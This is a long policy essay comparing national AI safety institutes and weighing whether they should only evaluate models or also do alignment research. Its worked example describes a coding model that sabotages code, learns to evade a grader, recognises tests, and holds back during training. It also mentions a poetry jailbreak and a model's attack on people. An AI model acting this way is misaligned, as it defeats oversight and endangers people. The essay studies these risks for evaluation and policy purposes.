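| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests for national security risks; compares US and foreign models | None listed | Helps guide AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed | $10 million a year |
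| European Union | European Commission | Tests general-purpose models for systemic risk; enforces the AI Act | None listed | None listed | €46.5 million to set up |
| Canada | Federal government | Plans not detailed in 2024 | Plans not detailed in 2024 | Partner in the Alignment Project | C$50 million over five years |
| France | Inria (computer science) and LNE (measurement) | Develops tests and runs regular testing campaigns | None listed | None listed | Unclear |
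| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Works out how to design and carry out tests | No research and development planned | None listed | Unclear |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Tests models | Research on safe model design | None listed | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 |

Singapore came closest to the British combination. Its institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up in June 2022, well before the Bletchley summit. Besides testing, its programme covered the safe design, development and deployment of models. Safe design could include alignment research, or it could mean only ordinary engineering precautions. CFG noted that the centre had to balance safety against other goals, such as encouraging people to use AI.

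France gave the job to two existing public bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE. It asked for new evaluations, the infrastructure to run them and a regular testing campaign, though it could have chosen a broad research programme, since Inria is a research organisation.

Japan's institute shows how loosely governments use the word "research". The institute had ruled out research and development, but CFG classed its role as research and development because it was working out how to design tests and studying possible standards. Both descriptions are fair if CFG counted designing tests as research and the institute counted only new technical work on AI systems.

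The European Commission designed the EU's AI Office to carry out the AI Act, and the office later took on the duties of a safety institute. More than 100 days after its launch, it still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. CFG suggested that the office might do better to focus on the law and leave risk assessment and safety work to a new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would separate regulation from research, much as the US separated testing from most research.

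Canada had announced few details by September 2024, but it had set aside C$50 million over five years. Australia, South Korea and Germany had joined the agreement to create a network of institutes and were at a similarly early stage.

### The network drops "safety" from its name

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments agreed that their institutes would promote "the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". They established the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). India and China are not on the list, and Germany is not a separate member.

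In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

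CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a new mandate as well as a new name. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members say they re-focused on the science behind evaluation. The network's later publications also deal with evaluation. One, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, covers good practice in automated tests. Another followed a meeting in Seoul that UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes.

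The network's shared remit is narrower than the one promised in 2024. The practical change was smaller, because most members had concentrated on evaluations, standards and coordination from the start. A common remit also has to suit members as different as the EU's regulator and Japan's small coordinating body, and nearly all of them do evaluations. Members can still do more at home under the new name, and the UK institute has continued its alignment research while coordinating the network.

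### Why the mandates differ

Much of what an institute is asked to do reflects the organisation that hosts it. NIST develops measurements and standards, and both the center's mandate and the House bill describe its research in those terms. The European Commission enforces laws, so its AI Office does too. Britain built a new organisation with no existing mission, meant to work like a "startup within government". France is a partial exception, since it had a computer science institute available but still asked mainly for evaluations.

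Budgets explain less of the difference between institutes. A center with $10 million a year would struggle to employ a large alignment team as well as its testers, and the UK institute, with the biggest annual budget in the table, has the broadest programme. But Canada, with an average of C$10 million a year, still joined the Alignment Project, so a small budget does not rule out supporting other people's research. The American government could also afford to give its center much more, and the center's budget partly reflects how much the government wants it to do.

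The effect of having large AI companies at home is impossible to separate from the other influences, because there are so few countries to compare and only one is home to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Parts of the American mandate do reflect it, such as the center's role as industry's contact in government and its opposition to burdensome foreign rules. A government with such companies might also expect them to do the alignment research. But the American government did not leave all of it to them, and AI Forge is based on the view that they neglect some of the necessary work.

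The best evidence of how politics affects an institute's work comes from comparing the US center in 2024 and 2026. It stayed at NIST with a budget of about $10 million, and the leading companies were still American, but the administration changed and the center's stated work moved from safety research towards security and competition with China. AI also advanced a great deal in those two years, which could have changed priorities under any president, though the same advances pushed the UK institute towards alignment research. The new administration assigned its planned interpretability and control research to DARPA, citing national security.

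## The case for confining institutes to evaluation

Supporters can defend an institute that only evaluates models on principle as well as on cost. It could still do research to improve its measurements, but it would leave alignment research to others. Supporters can argue that outside testing is a public job that developers cannot credibly do for themselves, and that companies and non-profits are better placed to do alignment research. They can add that a small organisation that tries to do both will do each worse, and that it will lose political support if its remit widens.

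Few people have made this whole case in public. Most of its arguments come from writers addressing other questions, such as how many models an institute should test or whether it needs legal powers.

### Why developers cannot vouch for their own models

A company that tests its own model usually wants to release it. Outsiders cannot tell whether its testers are scrupulous, because they have neither the model nor the full results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives this as a main reason for having an institute. At the time, the leading companies did most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, and there was no common standard of quality. The government wanted outside tests "independent of commercial pressures".

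It also argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, a tester may need to know which steps real attempts have failed at.

Even an honest company may choose the wrong tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body independent of government, spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. Its *Safety first?* (2024) reports that commercial incentives lead companies to focus on performance and on safety problems that could damage their reputation. Problems with a larger effect on society may get less attention.

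Outside tests have already led to changes. The UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release, according to the think tank CEPA. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety. Within a week it published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

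One argument for confining institutes to evaluation is that outsiders can check alignment research more easily than tests of unreleased models. If a company publishes a new training method, other researchers can try it on their own models, and if it publishes a proof, mathematicians can look for errors, so it hardly matters who had the idea. But outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model without access to it, so they have to trust whoever ran the test. On this view, a government adds more as a trustworthy tester than as another developer of methods.

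The difference is smaller in practice, since companies can keep their methods secret or claim successes that nobody else can reproduce. Supporters of an evaluation-only role can reply that an institute should test those claims too, and that testing them would still be evaluation.

Supporters of confining institutes to evaluation have more trouble with the fact that governments are not the only outside testers. CEPA mentions METR, a non-profit that specialises in testing whether models could copy themselves and spread, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming. If capable non-profits are a reason to keep governments out of alignment research, they are also a reason to keep governments out of some testing. The best reply is that a second independent test makes the first more credible, while a second team inventing the same alignment method adds little.

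### Dean Ball's case for measurement

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, set out a version of the division of labour in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* in early 2025, when the American institute seemed close to collapse. On the first day of the Trump administration, the White House personnel office had suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who made up nearly all of the institute's staff. The firings did not happen there, but the threat led Ball to ask what the institute was for.

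He argued that the federal government needed to know whether advanced models could help malicious people cause catastrophes. The institute already had talented staff and testing agreements with leading developers. It also had no regulatory powers, which removed most of his worries about government misuse. He wanted to keep it and increase its budget, since the government would otherwise have to build the same capacity elsewhere.

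Ball then proposed a much larger role for testing. He imagined a hospital's technology chief who wants an AI system to update health records. The regulator has told hospitals to use AI responsibly and to write a report explaining how they will do so, but neither the regulator nor the hospital knows what good performance would look like. Businesses cannot show they meet a standard that nobody has defined, so they write ever longer reports. Ball cited an estimate that such compliance adds 5 to 17 per cent to the cost of corporate AI use in the European Union.

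Ball saw this as a problem of measurement, which he called one of the "precise specialties" of the institute and of NIST. With a good test of how reliably an AI system updates records, the regulator could write a specific rule and the hospital could compare products. He thought the institute could publish tools for testing AI agents, give guidance to people who design tests, and perhaps pay for tests in particular industries, but he did not expect it to write tests for the whole economy.

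Ball's essay shows that an institute could easily spend a larger budget on evaluation, but it neither shows nor argues that the institute should avoid alignment research. He counted "assessing and mitigating" threats such as biological attacks among the basic functions of government, and his main complaint about existing tests was that too many dealt with a few catastrophic risks.

### How much testing remains to be done

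Several critics of the UK institute say its tests leave large gaps. Supporters of an evaluation-only role can cite this to argue that an institute should close such gaps before it starts alignment research.

The Ada Lovelace Institute gave three reasons why the tests of 2024 could not establish that AI systems were safe:

- Developers can game a test by training a model on the test questions, or by choosing the tests that suit it.
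- A small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so an institute may test one version while the public uses another.
- The safety of a system depends on where and how people use it, which a test of the model alone cannot capture.

The last problem is probably the hardest for an institute that tests general-purpose models. Suppose a local council uses one to advise people on welfare benefits. The institute has shown that the model refuses to help make weapons. The council connects the model to a database of rules that is partly out of date, and busy staff stop checking the answers. Some people then don't receive money they are owed. The weapons test was accurate, but finding this fault would have required testing the council's whole service, including its staff.

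The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators on tests like these, and wanted Parliament to give them power to demand access and block unsafe products. It warned that established safety regulators usually cost more than £100 million a year. That is well above the UK institute's whole budget, so a government that took this advice would have little left for alignment research unless it spent much more.

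The Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study of evaluation, *Under the radar?* (2024), that July. Andrew Strait, an associate director there, said policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on evaluations alone, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Two years later the organisation praised the UK institute's technical ability but said the institute was still disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The organisation proposed a separate regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release.

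Good tests are also becoming more expensive. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Cheap tests can do this by allowing too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a difficult attack once in 50 tries, testers who let it try ten times have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success. With 200 tries the chance is about 98 per cent, but the test costs twenty times as much. An attacker with enough money can pay for the extra tries, so an attack that failed in the cheap test may still succeed in practice.

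The range of subjects is growing too. The UK institute's research agenda includes whether models could manipulate people and how society will cope once AI is widespread, and it has been exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material. In June 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI systems tell users they are AI when asked, covering five languages in text and speech.

By the autumn, much of the criticism was about the institute's lack of power. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they developed more powerful agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path".

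*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. It calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The list includes the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of compulsory incident reports and of powers to halt a release, but it does not include a shortage of alignment research.

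These critics show that testing needs more money, access and authority, but not all of them want institutes to do only testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute also saw a "pressing need" for independent safety research in the public interest, as a counterweight to research that industry designs for itself. The MPs' list includes the lack of evidence that a model is safe before its release. More tests would supply some of that evidence, but the UK government conceded in 2023 that evaluations alone could not ensure that companies develop AI safely.

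### Two jobs for one staff

The UK institute has about 100 technical staff, so it has to choose what they work on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff its most critical asset and warn it against overstretching them. They want the institute to concentrate on work where it can add something unique, particularly because other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly compete with it. For this reason, they advise it against funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. They do not object to in-house research, and they think the institute could do somewhat less testing before release.

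Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty AI, a London company with contracts to help the institute test models, had a similar worry about the testing itself. In February 2024 he said the institute should set standards that other governments and companies could follow, because trying to test everything itself would create a backlog. The institute acknowledged that month that it could not test every released model. Warner's company might gain from a larger private market in testing, but he could still be right about the backlog. Following his advice would leave the institute with less testing to do and possibly more time for research.

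The harm from moving an institute's staff to alignment research depends on which tests it then drops or delays. Suppose it moves 15 of its 100 technical staff to an alignment team. If the remaining 85 skip testing some minor updates to old models, ministers will hardly notice. But if they finish testing a major new model a week after its release, the developer can't use the results to fix dangerous faults before the public gets it. Companies set the release dates, so an institute cannot easily spread this work over quieter months.

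Deadlines can also harm alignment research. The founders of the non-profit Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because they think people who join one to pursue an unusual approach find it hard to resist the pull of more urgent safety work. They worry about the same happening at Resolution. Alignment researchers at an institute that must test a new model every few weeks probably feel a similar pull. That would be a reason to house them elsewhere, though not necessarily outside government.

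One reader of Ball's essay, thinking mainly of Australia, argued that focused organisations are generally more likely to succeed at their tasks. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it for AI institutes. CEPA credits the UK institute with evaluating more than 30 leading models, and the institute had an alignment team for part of that time. Nobody can say which other tests it would have run without that team.

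### Does government alignment research duplicate company research?

Companies have advantages in alignment research. They own the most capable models, can retrain them, and can quickly put a successful method into a product. Geoffrey Irving himself helped establish training on human feedback, today's main alignment technique, while he worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Resolution's founders accept that people inside the companies, with close access to the best models, are best placed to tackle some problems.

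When the UK government announced its AI safety institute in 2023, unnamed critics said it might slow innovation or duplicate what technology companies were already doing, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. Their complaint was about the whole institute, including its testing.

The government had tried to prevent duplication. The institute's founding paper limited it to research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. The alignment team mostly kept to this rule with its theoretical work on debate and guarantees of honesty.

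Resolution's founders, by contrast, believe most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them purely empirical. They say company researchers mainly react to problems as they appear, which produces methods that work but give little insight into when they will fail.

For example, a company might find that its programming model sometimes hides errors, and train it until it hides none in 10,000 test jobs. By a standard statistical rule, the company can then be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate on similar jobs is below 0.03 per cent. The result is much weaker evidence about jobs unlike the tests, such as designing a new computer chip that no human can fully check. A theorist would ask what must be true of the training for the model to stay honest when it designs the chip. This work would not duplicate the company's, though both aim to make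 the model honest.

The founders stand to gain from this comparison because they are raising money for an organisation that would fill the gap they describe. They have not published a count of company projects that would let others check it. But several of them know the field well, and Irving has worked in two of the companies. Their description also fits the UK team's programme, which was unusually theoretical. On this evidence, the duplication argument is weak when applied to the team's work on debate and guarantees.

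The charge of duplication is more plausible against the institute's studies of existing models, which have become more prominent since the departures. After Mythos 5's attack on real people, both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute investigated the model's alignment. This duplication was useful because both had an interest in how people judged the model, Anthropic as its developer and the institute because the attack began in its test environment. Järviniemi and colleagues could also show that the problem was not confined to one developer.

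Outside scrutiny can also find problems a company has missed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety teams, yet outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in their work, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Academics in Italy, for instance, used poetry to get a model to provide instructions related to bombs. They found this failure of safeguards through a kind of testing, so the example supports outside scrutiny more than it supports government alignment research.

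A gap in company research also does not mean that a government institute should fill it. Resolution is now trying to fill the gap, and if it raises the money it hopes for, a new theory team at the UK institute could duplicate Resolution's work instead of the companies'. The team would also have to compete for staff in a field that Resolution's founders say is short of experienced researchers. They say their own hiring may make the shortage worse. For now, the risk of duplicating Resolution's work and the competition for staff are a better argument against government alignment research than the claim that companies already do it.

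### Mission creep and political support

Few people seem to have publicly criticised an institute's alignment research as mission creep, the gradual growth of an organisation's work beyond what it was set up to do. The closest named critics, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, object to research funding because it would overstretch the staff, not because it would exceed the mandate.

The charge would not fit the UK institute well in any case. The 2023 founding paper gave it three core functions: evaluation, "foundational AI safety research" and information exchange. The paper listed "novel approaches to safer AI systems" among the possible research projects. A year later, UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* described plans to discuss with other governments how to "measure and mitigate AI risks". The institute's current summary of its work similarly lists testing, advice to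 policymakers and research into solutions.

The research examples in the founding paper included the effects of training on synthetic data and ways to stop personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles. Proofs about debate training differ greatly from both, so a critic could still say that the research has drifted. However, the government left the list open and expected the institute to adjust its activities as the field changed.

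The political argument can succeed even if the charge is unfair, because an institute may lose support over things it never did. Ball thought the Biden administration had made AI safety deeply polarising by defining it to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction. Many people in Washington came to believe the American institute was trying to make AI "woke" or to censor it. Ball knew of nothing it had published that fitted this description, and he thought NIST was much more concerned with such issues than the institute. The confusion still made the institute harder to defend when its staff were at risk.

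Alignment research could attract the same suspicion. A government that studies how to make models follow human intentions will eventually be asked whose intentions it means. A tester who reports that a model can write a computer virus is less likely to face that question. But testing can also raise suspicion, since a government can test models for political bias, as the US center does when it looks for Chinese Communist Party talking points.

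A narrow remit also draws criticism. When the UK institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an American group, warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) against concentrating on deliberate misuse and neglecting faults in the systems themselves. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, argued instead that the institute was too focused on risk and should have become a centre for putting AI to use. The version published by ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, also refers to the institute's "limited relevance".

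The UK institute announced its move into research on mitigations less than a month after it changed its name. It widened its technical work just after narrowing its public image to security, apparently without much political damage. The US center would find this harder because its mandate is narrower. If its director started a large programme of alignment theory without new instructions, critics could fairly call it mission creep. Congress or the Commerce Department could remove that objection by adding the work to the mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise say that the wider role they want the UK institute to play in Britain's AI testing industry would need "a conscious political decision".

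## The case for alignment researchers inside government

Supporters of an evaluation-only role accept that an institute should check developers' claims about alignment. Supporters of in-house research argue that the people who check those claims need to have done alignment research themselves. They want the government to be a "smart buyer", with enough expertise of its own to judge what others sell or tell it. They also argue that alignment researchers will join an institute only if they can do research there, and that research inside government reaches ministers quickly.

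### Where the smart-buyer argument comes from

US federal spending on research and development grew from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion in the early 1960s. Organisations outside the government did over 80 per cent of the work. President Kennedy asked for a review of this system, which led to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell.

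Bell and his colleagues wanted the government to keep relying heavily on contractors, but as a "sophisticated buyer" that knew what it wanted and how to get it. Officials had to choose the work, supervise it and evaluate the results, and they needed enough technical knowledge to keep a contractor's advice from in effect becoming the decision. Bell's group also warned that a series of contracts, each sensible by itself, could gradually leave the government unable to manage its research.

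The reviewers thought government laboratories were already declining. Contractors offered better pay and often got the more interesting projects, leaving the laboratories with routine ones. The laboratories also had to help evaluate more and more contractors without extra staff, which took time from the research that attracted the best people. An institute that only reviewed companies' alignment claims might decline in the same way. The reviewers drew on questionnaires and on interviews at 28 sites, so their conclusions are mostly the informed judgement of people who ran large research programmes.

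British nuclear safety has a similar idea, the "intelligent customer". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a company that runs a nuclear site to be able to specify the work it commissions, supervise it and decide whether to accept it. According to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), decisions about contractors contributed directly to several disasters and near misses, including the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010.

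If contractors write a safety case for a nuclear site, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the operator to understand the limits of their analysis and be able to challenge it. The operator's staff need not know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves, so ONR does not require in-house research. The rule is also written for operators, whose closest equivalent in AI is the developer, whereas an institute that reads a developer's safety case is more like an ONR inspector.

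*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) explains why doing research might improve an organisation's judgement. It argues that a firm needs related knowledge to recognise and use new ideas from outside, and gains much of that knowledge as a by-product of its own research. If so, firms should spend more on research where outside knowledge is harder to absorb.

They tested this on 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms. Research spending rose with the importance of basic sciences such as physics to an industry. It did not rise with the importance of the applied sciences taken together, whose findings are usually closer to what a firm needs. Computer science was an exception, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences, perhaps because the field was moving so fast.

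This supports the smart-buyer argument only indirectly. Cohen and Levinthal studied manufacturers, not governments, and measured how much firms spent, not how well they judged other people's work. Their idea of "lockout" may still apply to governments. An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see which new results matter, and catching up will be more expensive. A government that waits until it urgently needs to judge alignment claims could have the same problem.

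### A safety case about sabotage

Suppose a company has built a model that writes code for its AI research. Early versions sometimes sabotaged the code with subtle bugs. In a safety case sent to the institute, the company claims that further training has removed this tendency. As evidence, it reports that the model sabotaged 60 of 2,000 test tasks before the training and none of another 2,000 afterwards.

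The table lists questions that an official should be able to ask. An experienced evaluator could judge the answers to some of them. Only someone who has done alignment research could judge the rest, because those answers depend on how training changes a model and how it can fail.

| Subject | Question | Who can judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the training examples include the test tasks or close copies of them? | Evaluator |
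| Training data | Did training reward the model for avoiding sabotage, or for sabotage that nobody noticed? | Alignment researcher |
| Test awareness | How often did the model write that it might be in a test? | Evaluator |
| Test awareness | Could it have recognised tests without writing so? | Alignment researcher |
| Generalisation | What work will the model do that the tests did not cover? | Evaluator |
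| Generalisation | Why should training on some tasks change its behaviour on others? | Alignment researcher |
| Missing evidence | Which test runs did the company leave out, and how did it count refusals? | Evaluator |
| Missing evidence | Could the model have held back during training, so that the tendency survived? | Alignment researcher |
| Missing evidence | Which experiment could have proved the claim wrong, and did the company run it? | Alignment researcher |

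The question about refusals comes up in real tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models often refused to take part. Testers learn little from a refusal about what the model would have done if it had accepted. If the imagined model refused 800 of its 2,000 tasks, the company has only 1,200 useful results. Souly and colleagues published their study through the institute's red team, so testers can evidently study sabotage in depth.

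Suppose a company trains a model not to sabotage its work by using a second model, a grader, to penalise any sabotage it finds. The first model sabotages 1,000 tasks and the grader catches 900. Training then discourages the kinds of sabotage the grader caught but rewards the kinds it missed in the other 100 tasks, so the model may learn to sabotage work only in ways the grader misses. If the company also used this grader to score the final tests, it would find no sabotage whether or not the training had worked. A researcher who has seen a model learn to fool a grader would ask for a check by some other method.

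Test awareness can weaken the evidence just as badly. With 2,000 clean results, the company can normally be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of sabotage is below 0.15 per cent. But if the model recognised 90 per cent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 200 results show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit rises to about 1.5 per cent. For a model that does 10,000 tasks a week, that raises the limit from about 15 sabotaged tasks a week to about 150.

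An evaluator can do this calculation but needs to know how many tests the model recognised as tests, which its written reasoning may not reveal. Researchers can look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, but someone has to know how far to trust that method.

The company has also offered only one type of evidence. AISI's alignment team expected a safety case to combine theory with tests of behaviour and evidence from inside the model. The team learned where such cases are weak partly by writing its own. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on a solution to exploration hacking, the problem behind the table's question about holding back. The sketch also assumes that the stakes are low, meaning roughly that no single mistake could be disastrous. The imagined company's case might fail here if the model could change the company's security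 systems.

UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explains that a detailed sketch of a safety case is easier to check for holes than a general argument, even when researchers have to guess many of the details. A researcher who has written such sketches might suggest testing a company's training on a copy of its model with a planted tendency to sabotage, as the institute's alignment team proposes in its design for such experiments.

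An official with no research background could now ask a company all nine questions from the table, but would have trouble judging the answers. If the company replied that it had found no trace of test awareness inside the model, the official would need to know how often such searches miss something. The company might also adopt a new training method the following year, with weaknesses that the questions don't cover. In-house researchers are therefore most useful while methods change faster than checklists can be updated, as they do now.

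### Recruiting researchers and advising ministers

In his 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recalls asking, before he joined the UK institute, what he would work on if other people were already doing evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. Irving had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and he would probably have been harder to recruit for a job that consisted only of testing.

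In its report, the Bureau of the Budget described challenging work as the most important element of a successful research organisation, and wanted laboratory directors to have some money for projects of their own choosing. But it also thought pay was a serious obstacle. When Kennedy sent the report to Congress, he stressed in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1962) that the government could not hope to have enough first-class scientists unless it paid them salaries reasonably close to those in private employment.

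The recruitment argument is partly circular. The UK institute recruited its first researchers when most of its technical work was evaluation, so it could attract good testers without offering them alignment research. Offering that research mainly attracts alignment researchers, which helps only if the institute needs them for some other reason. It also may not be enough to keep them, as the departures of 2026 showed.

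Irving himself joined mostly for policy reasons. He thought safety research was moving too slowly to keep pace with AI and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer decisions. He called his new job "technical work motivated by policy" and believed this kind of work lacked senior researchers even more than the rest of AI safety did.

Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he had often seen technical research inform important policy choices. He gave two public examples. In his first few days, he checked the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made around the 2024 summit. More recently, the British and other governments had paid close attention to the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos.

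Both examples show the value of technical experts in government, but neither is about alignment research, since the first was expert advice on a text and the second was testing. Irving says much of the other activity happened behind the scenes, so outsiders cannot tell whether alignment research had the same influence. The directors' letter of November 2026 is a slightly better example, because the directors needed to understand current safety methods to warn the Prime Minister about them. But they could perhaps have learned enough from other people's research.

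### Irving's change of mind

When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI developer, with its larger scale and closer access to the best models. In 2026 he wrote, "This was a bad take!" He had underestimated how much useful research people could do independently.

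He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. But he warns that company researchers can easily come to believe that the work they are best placed to do matters most. He thinks this tendency, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, helps explain why their safety research is so narrow.

Irving has worked on both sides and was correcting his own view, so his change of mind is worth taking seriously. However, his argument is for independence from AI companies, which universities and non-profits can also have. He himself writes that some of the institute's work is good because the institute is part of the government, and some because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. His next step was to start a non-profit. Both essays also encourage readers to apply for jobs at the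 institute, so he had a reason to present it favourably.

Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the American institute, gave a more practical reason for government research in a podcast interview (Frazier, Knight and Patja, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*, 2025). She said many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety research, while the government has money and can keep the work focused on safety. This is a good reason for the state to pay for research, but it favours in-house research only if the government cannot give outsiders the computing power they need.

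### Could outsiders supply the same judgement?

A government could ask outside advisers to read a company's safety case. Many of the best-qualified reviewers work for AI developers or recently did. The Bureau of the Budget supported a rule that advisers should not advise on matters that would directly affect their own organisations. Applied strictly, such a rule would bar a developer's employees, and probably its rivals' employees, from reviewing its safety case. University researchers would have fewer conflicts of interest, but if two of them disagreed about whether the company's training had worked, an official would still have to decide whom to believe.

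Secondees, who join an institute temporarily from another employer, would be available every day and could bring recent research experience. The Defense Science Board (1962), which advised the US Defense Department, proposed that university and industry scientists spend time in government laboratories and that government scientists take sabbaticals in universities or leading industrial laboratories. Such sabbaticals could help an institute's staff keep up with alignment research without the institute running a large programme of its own.

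ONR lets a nuclear operator count secondees from a parent company, and some contractors who work as part of its staff, towards the expertise it must keep. The operator must ensure that arrangements to replace these people's knowledge are in place before they leave. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure option. An AI institute could reasonably fill gaps with secondees from universities, but depending on them entirely would be risky.

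Contracted non-profits are probably the strongest alternative. The Bureau of the Budget thought well-led non-profits could be independent of both the government and the market, and sometimes quicker to set up than a government laboratory. A group such as Apollo Research or Resolution could answer many of the harder questions in the table, and its researchers could do research between reviews. But its managers would have an interest in winning the next contract, and the bureau thought work closely tied to government decisions was likely to need the government's own staff.

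In-house experts can also do harm. The Defense Science Board agreed that the government needed to supervise contractors well, but feared that supervision could become so tight that officials told researchers exactly what to do. If an institute's few alignment researchers all favoured the same theory, they might reject a good safety case because it used another approach. Using outside reviewers as well would reduce this risk. In-house staff would also help the institute choose those reviewers and, if it funds research, decide which projects to support.

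### How many researchers, and how much research?

One expert would not be enough. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a single person who translates outside research for colleagues may not help much if they lack the background to follow it. ONR expects operators to plan for the loss of anyone who is their only expert in a subject. The questions in the example cover training methods, model internals, test design and theory. Two people for each would make a team of eight, or about 8 per cent of the UK institute's technical staff.

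Eight people might be enough for a moderate number of reviews. Suppose five developers each submit four safety cases a year, and two researchers spend three weeks on each case. The reviews would take 120 researcher-weeks. If each researcher works 44 weeks a year, the team has 352 researcher-weeks, so reviews would take about a third of its time. If each review took six weeks, the share would rise to about two-thirds. The team would then be close to where the government laboratories were in 1962, with too little time for the research that keeps its members expert. On these rough assumptions, a smart buyer seems to need a small team with protected research time rather than a large laboratory.

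According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), David Bell told Congress that the government could learn which skills to keep only by doing development work itself. He therefore wanted in-house and contracted work to overlap. By the same reasoning, a government alignment team may need to duplicate some outside research, even if this looks wasteful, to find out what the government needs to know.

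Much of this research could be fairly routine. Researchers could reproduce published results, apply a company's training method to an open-weight model, or build a sabotaging model and see which tests catch it. ONR's standard is that a customer must be able to challenge an analysis but not necessarily do it, which supports research at this modest level. Cohen and Levinthal's work supports going a little further, because they suggested that some firms do basic research less for the results than for the background knowledge that lets them respond quickly to other people's discoveries.

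Alignment also differs from nuclear safety because it has few established methods to practise, and none is known to be reliable for the most capable future systems. Researchers who want to judge claims about such systems have to work on unsolved problems, so it is hard to separate staying competent from doing frontier research.

For an institute that wants to be a smart buyer, a project is worth doing in-house if it makes staff better judges of the claims they are likely to receive from developers. Trying to break a company's method for removing sabotage would easily qualify. A long effort to prove theorems about debate would qualify if developers planned to rely on debate, or if finding gaps in the arguments for debate taught staff to recognise similar ones in other safety cases. Otherwise it would need a different justification, such as that the problem is important and nobody else is working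 on it.

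## The case for funding alignment research outside government

A government that only wants to judge companies' alignment claims may need just a small team of its own. It could still pay universities and non-profits to do much more research, on the grounds that everyone can use the results. The UK institute tried this with the Alignment Project, the international fund it launched in July 2025.

### Why companies may pay for too little

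Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A published alignment method comes close, because once one company has shown how to train a model that reports its own errors, its rivals can read the paper and do the same.

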